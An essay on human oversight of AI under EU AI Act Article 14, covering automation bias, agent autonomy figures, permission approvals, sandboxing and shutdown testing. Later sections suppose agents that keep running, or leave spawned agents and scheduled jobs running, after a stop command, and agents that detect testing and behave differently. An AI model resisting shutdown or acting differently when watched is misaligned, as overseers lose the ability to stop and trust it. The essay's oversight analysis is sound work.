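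The argument concerns a government agency that wants to use an algorithm everyone admits can be wrong or unfair, for example to help decide who gets bail. The rules allow it because an official reviews each recommendation. But experiments show that people judge the quality of algorithmic advice poorly, deferring to bad advice and overriding good advice. The review therefore leaves in place the faults that made it necessary, while making the purchase look responsible and letting the agency and the vendor blame the official when a decision goes wrong.

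Uber's crash in Tempe closely fits this pattern, because the company relied on its operator to make up for the system's suppressed braking. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter makes the related complaint that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

Green proposes institutional oversight instead of relying on individuals. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could proceed.

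Defenders of Article 14 can answer that it does not excuse bad systems because a human oversees them. The act has separate requirements on risk management, data and accuracy, and Article 14 aims human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite them. VDE adds that the provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. This answers only part of the objection, because Article 14 does not require the assessment to include a trial with real overseers, or specify what result would be bad enough to stop a sale.

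Another reply is that people do more than catch errors. An applicant who thinks the hiring tool misjudged them may want a person to hear their side, even if that person is no more accurate than the tool. This is a good reason to offer an appeal but a poor reason to count the recruiter as a safeguard in the risk assessment. A standard could require the appeal without allowing the recruiter to be counted in this way.

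Institutions also fail at oversight, as Uber's supervisors did. A public review depends on evidence that the agency or the vendor selects, and for bail or hiring there may be no agreed right answer to measure against. Green's demand for evidence before deployment is still sound, because process plants already require the same for an operator's response to an alarm. Where nobody can show that overseers improve the outcome, assessors should give them no credit, and the system should be used only if it is acceptable without them.

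### Agents that act while nobody is looking

Article 14 seems to be written for a system that produces an output and a person who considers it. A software agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that an agent can change an outside system before anyone reviews the result. This raises questions of authority, monitoring and intervention that, they note, existing policies often do not directly address.

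Checking every action soon becomes impractical. An agent that acts every 2 seconds takes 1,350 actions in 45 minutes. A person who spends 20 seconds on each would need seven and a half hours to check them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most detailed figures on what people do instead. It covers the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, and agents that customers build on its models. Users can approve actions one at a time or have them all approved automatically, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. A "turn" here is the work the agent does between receiving a user's instruction and stopping.

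| Claude Code users | New | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users give approval less often and interrupt more often. Anthropic reads this as a change in strategy, from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. In the terms used for vehicles, this is a move from being in the loop to being on it. That reading is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users supervise well. They may give the agent harder tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt. People who disliked the agent may also have given up before they became experienced. An interruption may only mean that the user remembered something they had forgotten to ask for.

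The agents also worked for longer. The longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although a typical turn lasted less than a minute. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Like a takeover request, such a stop helps only with problems the system detects.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. This rate alone doesn't show that users are rubber-stamping requests, because if 95% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 95%. Judging how well users review requests requires knowing what share of the harmful ones they approve, which can't be worked out from a count of approvals.

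Anthropic has tried to fix this by having its agent ask for permission less often. In October 2025 the company reported that running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses it can reach, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. This follows the advice to car designers not to give people a monitoring job they will do badly. The remaining requests should be the ones worth reading, though Anthropic did not show that people read them more carefully.

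### Accepting a stop

A person who notices a problem needs the agent to stop. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control of its models above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

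The shutdown clause is easier to test than anything in Article 14 about awareness or understanding, because the test needs no human subjects. Testers can send a stop command to an agent at random points in thousands of tasks and count how often any activity continues. They should include other agents it started and jobs it scheduled for later, since stopping the main program may leave these running. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would again take about 3,000 trials without a failure, but a laboratory can run those overnight. The result would hold only if the agent behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and testers cannot assume this if it may be able to detect that it is being tested.

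An AI agent's stop control, like a factory stop button, should not depend on the software that may be at fault. A code of conduct only shapes how a model responds to being told to stop, so the deployer also needs an external way to cut off the agent's access, which works even if the model does not stop when told to.

NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work relevant to this second kind of control. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how developers undo an agent's unwanted actions. In February its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and another NIST centre proposed a project on agents' identity and authorisation. If each agent has its own identity and permissions, an administrator can revoke them without also shutting down the user's account. None of this work specifies how well a person must supervise an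 agent.

### Which lessons carry over from machines

Much of what applies to a driver applies to someone supervising an agent. People will probably watch an agent less closely if it is nearly always right, as they do with other reliable automation. Harm also continues while the person reacts. If an agent deletes 100 files a second and the user takes 5 seconds to react, 500 files are gone before the stop button takes effect.

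The state after the stop also matters. An agent that halts halfway through reorganising a database may leave it unusable. Databases have long handled this problem with transactions, in which a group of changes either all take effect or none do. A stop that finishes or cancels the current transaction is a reasonable equivalent of the controlled stop in a factory.

The numbers from cars do not apply to most software, which can wait for a person to think in a way that a car at 120 km/h cannot. This is true even before irreversible actions, such as paying an invoice or emailing a customer. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions of agents on its public platform and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. That would still be 8,000 in every million, but it is few enough for an agent to pause before many of them.

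| Kind of action | Time available to the person | What a test should count |
|---|---|---|
| Can wait, such as a payment | As long as they need | Harmful requests that people approve |
| Can be undone, such as an edit to a file with a backup | Until someone relies on the result | Failed or incomplete restorations |
| Can do neither, such as blocking an attack on a network | Possibly less than a second | Harm when nobody responds |

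For actions that can wait, the probability of late completion falls to almost zero, and the remaining risk is a wrong decision. Copying a 10-second takeover limit from Regulation 157 would be pointless here, and could do harm if the agent went ahead when the 10 seconds ran out. If no one responds, the agent should keep waiting by default. For actions in the last row, a person can contribute only beforehand, by limiting what the agent may do.

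Software also allows a test that would be too dangerous on a road. A company can insert a fake harmful request among the real ones, block it from having any effect, and record whether the user approves it. If 10,000 users each saw one such request a month, the company would have 10,000 trials a month in real working conditions, far more than any driving simulator has produced. Users should know that the company does this, which may have the added benefit of making them read more carefully. If they still approved one fake request in five, risk assessors would have to treat human approval as a weaker safeguard than an operator's response to an alarm in a chemical plant.
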